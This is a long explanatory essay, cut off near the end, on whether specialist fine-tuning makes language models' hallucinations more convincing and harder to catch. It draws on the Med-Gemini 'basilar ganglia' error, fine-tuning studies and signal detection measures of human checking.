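# Does specialist training make a language model's errors more convincing and harder to catch?

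## Specialist models, and what makes an error plausible or detectable

A developer makes a specialist language model by taking a general-purpose model, called the base model, and training it further on the text or tasks of one field, such as medicine, law, finance or science. Developers do this to serve a profession better, but specialist models still hallucinate, which means they make statements that are false or that the source they should be based on does not support. They word these statements in the profession's vocabulary, which may lead readers to believe more of them and catch fewer, especially readers with no training in the field.

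A 2024 preprint introducing Med-Gemini, Google's family of medical models built on its general model Gemini, included a report that Med-Gemini had written on a head CT scan. The report listed an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood), but the brain has no "basilar ganglia". The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) explains that the phrase combines the names of the basal ganglia, which help with movement, learning and emotion, and the basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem. Doctors typically treat problems in these two places very differently.

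A layperson can judge the finding only by its surface, which looks right. It has Latin-sounding anatomy, a side of the body, an age for the damage, and the clipped grammar of a radiology report. A neurologist can see that the anatomy combines two names that do not belong together. Bryan Moore, a board-certified neurologist, noticed this and told Google. But the preprint had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals had reviewed it before publication, so expertise alone was evidently not enough to catch the error.

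Google called the phrase a misspelling. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that he thought a hallucination was much more likely than a typo. *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024) now has a caption under the image that attributes the error to the training data, from which the model learned "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal". The caption adds that the meaning of the report is unchanged. This claim has some merit, since the model had found real damage that the original radiologist missed.

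### Making a specialist model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. Continued pretraining repeats the method that first produced the weights, predicting the next word in raw text, but uses large amounts of text from the specialist field, such as journal articles or court judgments. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which concerns industrial 3D printing, describes the usual distinction, in which pretraining on field text adds knowledge and training on example answers adjusts behaviour. *ADEPT* (2025) lists reinforcement learning as another method, in which the developer rewards better answers instead of writing them out. In practice the stages overlap, and the *ADEPT* recipe mixes raw text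 with example answers.

Changing every weight is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) writes it as

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is a frozen matrix of weights with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in its place, or 0.4% as many. QLoRA saves further memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. *HPC-LLM* (2026), which describes an assistant for users of supercomputers, presents both as ways to adapt a model on modest hardware.

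LoRA takes fewer resources than full training but can teach a model about as much. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compared the two on a model with one billion weights, using questions about events before and after the model's original cut-off date. The smallest LoRA adapters fell slightly short of full training, and those of higher rank matched or slightly beat it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* also found the two methods about equal in most of the training that follows pretraining, with even small ranks sufficient for reinforcement learning. The methods differ more in what the model loses, and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that models trained with LoRA lose less of what the base model could do.

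A model trained on a specialist text can still get most questions about it wrong. In *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, on a 300-page history book and then tested them with multiple-choice questions about it. The model answered 29.4% correctly after LoRA, 30.4% after full fine-tuning, and 39.2% after MiCA, the method the paper proposes.

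A retrieval system looks up documents when it answers a question and gives them to the model without changing the model's weights, so retrieval is not a form of training. Many products use both. Med-Gemini, for example, combines medical fine-tuning with web search. If such a product makes fewer mistakes than its base model, that comparison alone doesn't show that the training was responsible.

Continued pretraining can change what a model knows, and it also makes the model's prose more like that of the field. Fine-tuning on example answers reliably changes style. It can also change how readily a model declines to answer, because a model trained on examples that always answer doesn't learn to say that it does not know. Whether fine-tuning can add facts is much less certain. LoRA and QLoRA can have any of these effects, within the limits that the rank sets. Retrieval supplies facts for one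 answer at a time, and it can make a system decline when the documents contain nothing relevant. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, describe a retrieval system for urology that recognised "Aadhises" as an invented disease and declined to answer about it.

### Plausible to whom, detectable by whom

Plausibility is how likely a given reader is to believe a statement before checking it. Detectability is the share of errors that a given checker (a layperson, an expert or a program) finds with the time and sources available. Both depend on who or what is assessing the statement, as well as on the statement itself. For example, most people who saw "basilar ganglia" found it highly plausible, but Moore did not find it plausible at all.

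Time and sources matter as much as training. A layperson with an anatomy atlas and five minutes could find that the index has no entry for basilar ganglia. They might do worse with a search engine, which may well turn up other documents containing the slip if it is as common as Google says.

Automatic fact-checkers have the same trouble. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) ran two of them on paragraphs that language models had written about scientific concepts. One compared the claims with a survey paper on the topic, the other with recent web pages. Across six models, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The researchers attributed most of the gap to the different evidence each program consulted, though the programs also compute their scores somewhat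 differently.

An uncaught error is one that the model makes and the checker accepts. Its rate follows from two other quantities:

rate of uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

As an invented example, suppose a base model gets 20 statements in 100 wrong and a reader catches half of the errors, so ten get through. A specialist model gets only 12 wrong, but its professional prose is so good that the reader catches only a quarter of them, so nine get through. The reader catches the specialist's errors half as often but is still slightly better off. More errors would get through with the specialist than with the base model only if the reader caught fewer than one in six of the specialist's errors. Judging which model is more dangerous therefore requires knowing both how often each one errs and how often readers catch its errors.

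### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates two reasons a reader can miss errors. The first is low sensitivity, where sensitivity is how well someone can tell false statements from true ones. The second is a bias toward accepting statements, where bias is how readily someone objects, given the same degree of doubt. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying this framework to people who oversee AI systems.

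Both follow from two rates. Let H be the share of false statements that a reader flags (hits) and F the share of true statements that she flags by mistake (false alarms). The function Z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

bias: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A reader who flags 80% of false statements and 20% of true ones has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a bias (c) of zero. If she comes to trust the tool and requires more evidence before objecting, c might rise to 1 while her sensitivity stays the same. She would then flag 44% of the false statements and 3% of the true ones. If 12% of the tool's statements are false, her uncaught errors would rise from 2.4 to 6.8 per 100 statements. Her overall accuracy would still improve, from 80% to 90%, because most statements are true and she would wrongly flag fewer of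 them. Measured by accuracy alone, she would therefore seem to have become a better checker, even though she missed more errors.

Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the American hospital system Providence, described to The Verge how such a shift might happen. A program expands a doctor's shorthand "ASA 325 mg qd" into an instruction to take aspirin every day. After enough correct expansions, the doctor stops reading them and misses one in which "ASA" is wrongly expanded as the name of an anaesthesia scale, despite knowing the difference as well as before.

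There is experimental evidence that a tool can shift people's bias without changing their sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether a given theme was present in puzzles of 16 words. Some worked unaided, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time, in one of four designs. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation had a lower threshold, meaning they needed less evidence before they said yes. The shift was 0.19 for a bare recommendation and 0.34 for one with an explanation and cues about uncertainty. A fourth design offered evidence to explore but no recommendation, and the threshold there stayed close to that of people working alone. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge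 had no effect on the threshold.

The shift was towards seeing a theme, which is not quite the same as accepting whatever the AI recommended. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were laypeople who differed in how well they knew such puzzles, so doctors reading scans might behave differently.

The distinction between sensitivity and bias matters for specialist models because the remedies differ. If professional wording makes false statements look just like true ones, it reduces readers' sensitivity, and a warning to be careful will mostly make them reject more true statements along with the false ones. A warning might work if the problem is bias, for example if the word "medical" in a product's name makes readers too ready to accept what they read.

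### Precision, recall and macro-F1

Studies of automatic checkers report their results as precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of a checker's assignments to a category that are right, and recall is the share of the category's true members that the checker found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), a kind of average that is low if either is low.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues built a program that checks whether a citation written by a language model refers to a publication that exists, and compared its results with a manual check of 115 citations. The program accepted 31 real citations and rejected 73 fabricated ones, but it also accepted 8 fabricated citations and rejected 3 real ones.

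| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real citations | 31 of 39 (79%) | 31 of 34 (91%) | 85% |
| Fabricated citations | 73 of 76 (96%) | 73 of 81 (90%) | 93% |

Macro-F1, here 89%, is the average of the categories' F1 scores, with each category counting equally regardless of its size. Recall on the fabricated citations measures how detectable they are to this program, which finds 90% of them and misses 8. The program checks only whether a cited paper exists, so it would accept a real paper that does not support the claim attached to it.

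Macro-F1 is useful when errors are rare. A checker that accepts everything from a tool with a 12% error rate is right 88% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 47%, the average of its F1 scores on true statements (94%) and false ones (zero).

### Three claims in one

The claim that specialist training makes errors more convincing and harder to catch combines questions that need separate tests. The first is how often the model makes errors, because that determines how many there are to catch. Testing this requires an answer key, a comparison between the specialist model and its own base model, and a fixed definition of error. Heydari and Alavi found no agreed definition of hallucination in the medical literature, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare. Abu Ahmad and colleagues also note that some scientific models decline to answer more often than their base models do, which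 can lower a model's error count even if it gets no more answers right.

Believability depends on readers, so the direct test is to show people false statements from both models, with no way to check them, and count how many they accept. Some studies instead measure the wording, such as how confident it sounds, but this quicker method doesn't show whether anyone was persuaded.

Measuring how well people catch errors requires known errors and a checker whose time and sources are specified. How believable an error is can differ from how easy it is to detect. A fabricated court case may convince every reader at first, even though a single search of a legal database would expose it. A subtly wrong drug dose may look doubtful to a nurse who has no way to check it.

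The Med-Gemini report is mainly evidence about checking, and it covers a single case, in which a specialist model's error got past many qualified people. Neither Corrado and Barral nor The Verge reports what plain Gemini would have written for the same scan, so we can't tell whether medical training made this mistake harder to spot than plain Gemini's would have been.

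## Reasons to expect specialist errors to be harder to catch

Even without a comparison between Med-Gemini and plain Gemini, there are four reasons to expect specialist training to make errors harder to catch. A model may learn a profession's style faster than its facts. Training on new facts may damage its recall of old ones, and training on example answers may teach it to answer every question. Training may also remove the obvious errors first and leave the subtle ones. These effects can occur together, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others, and much of it comes from short trivia questions rather than professional work.

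### Learning style before facts

For each word that a model has to predict in training, it incurs a penalty that depends on how much probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Training reduces the total:

loss = −Σ log P(next word | preceding words)

The training loss counts every word equally, whether it carries a diagnosis or belongs to a stock phrase. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 radiology reports, of which 600 contain the words "no evidence of acute haemorrhage". If a fact about a rare condition appears in only one report, each pass through the data trains the model on the stock phrase 600 times and on the rare fact once. The model can reduce its loss a good deal just by learning how radiologists write, so it may sound like a radiologist well before it has learned the rare fact.

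*Gradual Learning* (2024) cites earlier work finding that models mostly pick up the style of their fine-tuning data, not its facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues argue in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) that a model needs extensive evidence to learn a new fact reliably, and that fine-tuning sets are comparatively small. Continued pretraining weakens this effect if the text repeats the same fact in many places.

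Porwal and colleagues (2026) give a small example of the result in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library that was probably not in the model's earlier training data. The fine-tuned model's answers to test questions contained 2.36 specialist terms on average, compared with 1.58 in the reference answers. But the model's answers were also nearly twice as long, so the terms made up a slightly smaller share of the text.

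The researchers then asked about 16 functions (named commands in the library) whose names don't reveal what they do. The model described three correctly but couldn't name any of them when given a task that called for it. It correctly described 20 of 23 functions with self-explanatory names, but only nine of these passed the naming test, and it could pick just one of the nine from a list of similar names. It had apparently guessed the descriptions from the names, and a reader who saw only the descriptions would have had little way to tell. Porwal and colleagues didn't measure how the base model wrote, so their study can't show that fine-tuning added the vocabulary. A later section covers a related case, in which a weak model trained to imitate a stronger one's answers may copy the style without the accuracy.

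### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it worse at recalling facts from its earlier training. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with short questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

The researchers first tested which facts the model could already recall. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its most likely answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They classed a fact as highly known if the most likely answer was always correct, maybe known if it was correct only some of the time, weakly known if the correct answer appeared only among the random samples, and unknown if the correct answer never appeared. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

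The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested it on questions whose answers were not in the training data, so the model had to rely on what it already knew.

It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all and its accuracy had dropped. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship as

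accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where accuracy is a percentage, and K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer, each as a fraction of the training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of that half costs about 4 points. The accuracy of the model trained on such a set did fall by about that much, from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes. The damage extended to kinds of question that were absent from the training data, although the coefficients there were less than half as large. Learning where obscure places are could therefore make the model worse at naming the founder of a company.

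Training on one category of fact at a time had clearer effects:

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model trained only on unknown facts even lost many of the facts it had known best. Its accuracy on test questions about those facts was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

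Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that training on true facts can have a similar harmful effect if the model saw them in pretraining but stored them poorly. A model asked for an obscure person's occupation can use what it has stored about that person, or it can take a shortcut and give a common occupation, such as "actor". If it has stored little about the person, the shortcut reduces the loss more, so training strengthens the shortcut.

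Ghosal and colleagues proved for a very small model that this harm can spread. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which sets how much each word of the input contributes to the next prediction. Training on a poorly stored fact moves attention away from the person's name and towards the words that mark the type of question. Those words recur in every question of that type, so the change also affects questions about people whose details the model has stored. It gets a stored fact wrong when

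attention to the name ≤ d ÷ S

where S measures how strongly the model associates the name with the right answer and d is a constant. A weakly stored fact has a low S, so a small loss of attention is enough to suppress it.

Researchers tested the theory on a real model using questions whose answers were all "USA", "soccer" or "actor". Half the questions were about well-known subjects and half about obscure ones. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on each half and asked both copies questions with other answers. The copy trained on well-known subjects got 44.5% right, and the copy trained on obscure subjects got 37.4%. The gap grew as the test questions became more obscure, which matters for specialist models because much professional knowledge is obscure.

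On multiple-choice history questions, a Llama model scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half of the material and 55.6% after training on the less familiar half. Training on everything gave 58.8%, so adding the less familiar half lowered the score.

The shortcut tends to produce believable errors. "Actor" is a sensible answer to a question about someone's occupation, and a reader who has never heard of the person has no reason to doubt it. A medical model might give a drug's usual dose for a patient who needs a different one. A model trained on finance might insert a figure it memorised about one company into a summary of another company's report. But Ghosal and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not show the wrong answers to readers.

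Later experiments have found the same kind of damage in newer models. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. The smallest model learned the question-and-answer format within two passes over the training data, and its accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy was stable.

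To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the locations of invented places. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Learning a million of these reduced the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points. When the invented places had random codes for names, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points, however many the model learned. New facts seem to interfere with old ones mainly when the names are similar. Professional vocabularies contain many similar names, like "basal" and "basilar", so specialist training may be especially prone to this interference. However, the experiment did not include professional text.

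Far fewer than 50 passes can also cause severe damage. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found it after three, which is within the range they consider typical. They invented biographies and taught a model some of them through continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on questions in which one type of fact, such as the university each person attended, was entirely new. The model's accuracy on that type of fact fell by more than half, even for people whose biographies it had already learned.

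Even small amounts of new material did harm if the training set had no familiar facts of the same type. Attention to people's names also weakened, as Ghosal and colleagues' theory predicts. Adding a little familiar material late in training undid much of this harm.

Becker and colleagues tested more ordinary training data, general requests with answers written by volunteers. They edited the answers so that the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could already recall all, half or none of the factual claims in them. They then asked the resulting models for 500 short biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims from the model trained only on familiar claims, 39.5% from the model trained on an even mixture, and 39.1% from the model trained only on unfamiliar claims. Almost all of the drop had occurred by the even mixture, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found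 that the harm grew steadily with the share of new facts. The training answers also differed somewhat in how many claims they contained, which may have affected the results.

### Never declining to answer

If every question in the training set has an answer, training makes a model more likely to attempt an answer to any question and less likely to write "I don't know". Nothing in the examples links the choice between these responses to what the model has stored. When it later meets a question it can't answer, it responds in the same confident prose it uses for questions it can answer.

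If a model hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong, even a layperson can use the hedging to decide what to check. Once all answers sound equally sure, readers lose that clue and become worse at telling wrong answers from right ones.

There is some evidence that models learn from their fine-tuning examples to answer unfamiliar questions confidently. According to *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those responses were all confident, we should expect the wrong answers to sound confident too. Abu Ahmad and colleagues found that scientific models used more assertive wording than their base models while giving lower probabilities to the words they produced. This is consistent with models learning confidence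 from their examples, but learning the style of scientific papers could have the same effect.

Kaplan and colleagues' results with invented places show a limit to this explanation. The model also had to answer every question about the randomly coded places, yet it forgot almost nothing, so a habit of always answering can't explain why new facts damage old ones. But the researchers measured the damage with questions the model had previously answered correctly, which leaves open whether it would decline a question it had never been able to answer.

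### Removing the obvious errors first

Specialist training can lower the share of errors that readers catch without making any individual error harder to catch. It may correct crude errors, such as placing an organ on the wrong side of the body, because the field's texts repeatedly state the correct fact. Subtle errors, such as missing an exception to a rule, may survive because the texts rarely mention the exception. The remaining errors would then be harder to catch on average, even if the model's writing style stayed the same.

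In a hypothetical example, a general model and a specialist model each answer 100 questions. The general model makes 20 crude errors and 10 subtle ones. Readers catch 80% of the crude errors and 20% of the subtle ones. The specialist makes 5 crude errors and 9 subtle ones.

| Model and readers | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 30 | 18 (60%) | 12 |
| Specialist, same catch rates | 14 | 5.8 (41%) | 8.2 |
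| Specialist, more trusting readers | 14 | 1.45 (10%) | 12.55 |

In the second row, readers catch each kind of error at the same rate as before. They catch a smaller share overall because most of the specialist's errors are subtle, but they miss fewer errors in total. Here too, a lower catch rate does not by itself mean more harm.

In the third row, readers trust the specialist more and check less, so they catch only 20% of its crude errors and 5% of its subtle ones. They miss slightly more errors than with the general model, even though the specialist makes fewer than half as many. These counts treat all errors as equally harmful. If subtle errors did more damage, the specialist could be worse than the general model even if readers missed fewer of its errors than they do here.

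A study that reports only the overall catch rate can't show whether specialist training changed the mix of errors or how well readers check. To separate the two, it would need to compare similar errors from the specialist and general models, or show readers the same error in both styles.

Training also may not remove crude errors first. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model for 50 passes on facts it did not know, it began to fail on questions it had always answered correctly before. Readers might well notice such errors easily, so training on new facts could sometimes make a model's errors more obvious.

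### Reasons to expect the opposite

Specialist training can improve a model's use of what it knows. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, the model got only 20.1% of the questions right before fine-tuning, and even the copy trained on obscure subjects did much better, though some of the gain may have come from learning the format. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran, 2023) also describes evidence that fine-tuning on one set of facts improves answers about others, but reports that side effects can eventually outweigh the gain. Gekhman and colleagues got their best results by training on facts the model recalled only some of the time, which suggests that fine-tuning teaches more than style.

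Developers can also reduce the damage to old facts. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises a model during training if its predictions move too far from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model learned almost as many new facts as it did without self-distillation, but its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. Fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions lowered the model's factual accuracy by about 2.5 points without self-distillation and raised it by about 3 points with it.

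Training a model to decline to answer can do more, because it prevents some errors that readers would otherwise have to catch. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which the model didn't know half the facts and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The trained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions. Without the replacement, the model answered every question, getting 43 right and 57 wrong per 100.

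Becker and colleagues found a similar result with longer answers. They removed from the training examples any claims that the base model couldn't consistently recall, and turned an example into a refusal if too little was left. The model then declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning. Their figures imply that its unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while its supported claims fell from about 5,100 to 2,600. In a separate test, it declined 66% of questions about invented concepts, up from 44%, but a larger share of its refusals were mistaken.

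A lawyer or doctor may well accept fewer answers in return for fewer false ones, but it is less clear how well readers would check the answers that remain. If a tool often replies "I don't know", readers may trust it more when it does answer. As with the more trusting readers in the example above, that extra trust could offset some of the benefit of having fewer false answers.

Professional wording can also make errors easier to find. A checker can compare "325 mg once daily" with the entry in a drug reference, but "a low dose is usually fine" is hard to prove wrong. Abu Ahmad and colleagues define overclaiming as overstating the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a scientific claim, and they regard such statements as usually unsuitable for fact-checking. A specialist model that replaced them with exact terms and figures would give a checker more to look up.

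Exact terms and figures make an error easier to find only if somebody checks them. They also make an answer sound expert, so the same wording that could help a pharmacist with a drug reference find an error could persuade a patient without a reference to accept it.

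## Science and finance: base models compared with their fine-tuned versions

Researchers have tested whether specialist training adds or removes errors by giving a specialist model and its base model the same task and scoring both. The results from science, finance and astronomy conflict. Most scientific models scored slightly worse than their bases when writing about science, and a small model trained on financial text invented amounts of money in most of its summaries. Some astronomy models, however, answered exam-style questions much better than their bases did. None of these studies tested whether readers believed the errors. They mainly show how often models err, and give some evidence about how many errors a program can find.

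### Seven scientific models and their bases

Abu Ahmad and colleagues built a benchmark called SciFactCheck from 2,500 scientific concepts, 500 in each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Most of the concepts came from survey papers with more than 100 citations, but those in the arts and humanities came from an online encyclopedia of philosophy. Each model had to write a 200-word paragraph about each concept and then list references to support it. The prompts contained no source documents.

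The researchers tested 18 models, including seven pairs of a specialist and its base. The specialists were SciLitLLM (two sizes, built on Qwen 2.5), S1-Base (two sizes, on Qwen 3), SciTulu (two sizes, on Tulu 2) and OpenScholar (on Llama 3.1), which its developers designed to work with retrieval. Their training differed greatly. S1-Base went through continued pretraining on 170 million scientific documents, among other training, whereas SciTulu was trained only on example answers, about 70,000 of them on scientific literature. The other four models were two commercial systems and two chat versions of Llama 2.

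The study used five measures. Two reflect how many of a paragraph's claims are supported by the survey paper (OpenFActScore) or by recent web pages (VeriScore). Linguistic certainty is a program's rating, from 1 to 6, of how confident the wording sounds. Parametric certainty is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote, so values closer to zero mean more confidence. The fifth measure scores the references from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more citations of publications that exist.

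These are the medians for all the general models and all the scientific ones:

| Measure | General | Scientific | Size of difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in the survey paper | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| Support on the web | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
| Linguistic certainty | 4.837 | 4.869 | 0.15 |
| Parametric certainty | −0.125 | −0.154 | 0.36 |
| Valid citations | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0.22 |

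All five differences are statistically significant, but with 2,500 answers from each model even a trivial difference would be. Cohen's d, in the last column, is more informative. It is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen answer from a general model would outscore one from a scientific model about 54% of the time at a d of 0.15 and 60% of the time at a d of 0.36, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The median of zero for citations means that at least half of the scientific models' reference lists earned no credit.

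### Confident wording and internal confidence

Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific models are "internally less confident yet linguistically more assertive" than general ones. That would be a bad combination for readers, who see only the wording. The individual pairs give the conclusion much less support than the group medians do. In this table, each cell gives the base model's average first and the specialist's second:

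| Specialist | Support in the survey paper | Linguistic certainty | Parametric certainty | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 4.765 → 4.821 | −0.166 → −0.228 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 4.782 → 4.747 | −0.116 → −0.173 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 4.787 → 4.793 | −0.360 → −0.374 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 4.850 → 4.912 | −0.097 → −0.141 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
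| SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 4.807 → 4.791 | −0.114 → −0.105 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
| S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 4.833 → 4.853 | −0.149 → −0.108 | 0.373 → 0.231 |
| SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 4.793 → 4.802 | −0.205 → −0.169 | 0.300 → 0.177 |

Only three fine-tuned models, SciTulu 7B, OpenScholar 8B and S1-Base 8B, show both more assertive wording and lower internal confidence than their base models. OpenScholar's change in wording is not statistically significant. SciLitLLM 14B shows the reverse, with less assertive wording and higher internal confidence than its base.

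The effect of specialist training on internal confidence seems to depend on model size. All four specialists with seven or eight billion weights assigned their words lower probabilities than their bases did, while all three larger ones assigned higher probabilities. The typical probability per token fell from 91% for the smaller Qwen 3 to 87% for the S1-Base model built on it, but rose from 86% for the larger Qwen 3 to 90% for its specialist. Some changes are substantial, with d for single pairs reaching 1.8 in one direction and 1.4 in the other. The group figure is 0.36 because these opposite effects largely cancel out.

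Part of the remaining gap comes from the two Llama 2 chat models, which are outside the seven pairs and are among the most confident models in the study. Without them, the gap between the averages for general and scientific models shrinks from 0.032 to 0.013. Parametric certainty can also vary for reasons unrelated to science. Llama 2 chat and Tulu 2 are both general models made from Llama 2, yet at each size they differ more on this measure than Tulu 2 and SciTulu do.

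A model can also assign a low probability to one wording of a fact it has stored well. If it has learned several ways to phrase the fact, it must divide its probability among them, so the low probability may reflect uncertainty about the wording.

The change in wording is more consistent but very small. Five of the seven specialists wrote more assertively than their bases, but the average across the pairs rose only from 4.80 to 4.82 on the six-point scale, and the largest rise was 0.06. Readers probably wouldn't notice the difference. Every model was prompted to write only factual claims, which discourages hedging and may have hidden a larger difference.

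Across six of the models, three of them specialists, linguistic certainty had almost no correlation with any other measure. A paragraph's tone was therefore already a poor guide to its accuracy, and specialist training could not have made it a much worse one. However, the certainty scores were averages for whole paragraphs and varied little, so they can't show whether a hedge on a single sentence would have been a useful warning.

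### Citations and supported claims

The specialist's citation score is lower than its base's in all seven pairs, which makes this the study's most consistent result. A lower score can mean that a model fabricated a larger share of its references, or just that it gave fewer of them. If a model lists n references and v of them exist, the score combines

precision = v ÷ n

recall = v ÷ 5, up to a maximum of 1

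in the same way as F1, where five is the median number of references across all models and prompts. Suppose a base model lists ten references, four of them real, and a specialist lists five, two of them real. Each fabricated 60% of its references, but the base scores 0.53 and the specialist 0.40.

All seven specialists gave fewer references than their bases. S1-Base 8B averaged 5.9 per prompt, compared with 12.5 for its base, and SciTulu 70B averaged 2.1, compared with 5.1 for its base. Some specialists also declined more often. S1-Base 32B gave no references for 304 of the 2,500 prompts, while its base gave none for only three.

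The published averages give a rough estimate of the share of each model's references that were real. For three pairs, the share is about the same for specialist and base: 31% for OpenScholar, 30% for SciTulu 70B and 20% for SciLitLLM 7B. The other specialists that gave enough references to judge have a lower share than their base models: SciLitLLM 14B (27%, against 30% for its base), S1-Base 8B (15% against 19%) and S1-Base 32B (22% against 31%). These estimates don't account for how much the number of references varied from prompt to prompt, but they suggest that only some of the specialists fabricated at a higher rate. The others mostly gave fewer references, which is inconvenient for readers but doesn't mislead them.

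A person checked a sample of references from SciTulu 7B and the base model Llama 3.1 8B and found that 35 existed, but ten of those had no bearing on the concept. All ten were in the arts and humanities.

Length also complicates the results on supported claims. VeriScore rewards a paragraph for containing up to 19 supported claims, the median number of claims per paragraph being 19. If n is now the number of claims in a paragraph and p the share that web pages support, the score is

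VeriScore = p × 2n ÷ (n + 19)

as long as no more than 19 claims have support. To save money, the researchers ran VeriScore on only three of the pairs. SciLitLLM 7B scored lower than its base (0.549 against 0.594), and OpenScholar scored higher than its base (0.629 against 0.604). But SciLitLLM made fewer claims per paragraph than its base (14.4 against 17.1), and OpenScholar made more (19.2 against 17.8). Solving the formula for p with these averages gives a supported share of 64% for SciLitLLM and 63% for its base, and between 62% and 63% for both OpenScholar and its base. For SciTulu 70B and its base, it is about 69% for both. On this rough estimate, specialist training barely changed how often the claims had support on the web. Abu Ahmad and colleagues attribute OpenScholar's higher score to retrieval, but it may just have written more.

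The comparison with survey papers gives stronger evidence of harm. Support fell clearly for five of the seven specialists and stayed about the same for the two SciTulu models. Short answers score lower on this measure, which may explain part of SciLitLLM's decline. Length can't explain the decline for S1-Base, because both S1-Base models made more claims than their bases. But those extra claims might be true and missing from the one survey paper the program used.

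It is also unclear how well these programs identify false claims. To test them, the researchers recruited two people per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in it, to judge 958 claims. Both people considered only 654 of the claims definite enough to check. They disagreed, for example, about "silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants", which doesn't say what the coatings are superior to.

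On the claims that both were willing to check, they agreed about the facts 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa shows how much better this is than chance:

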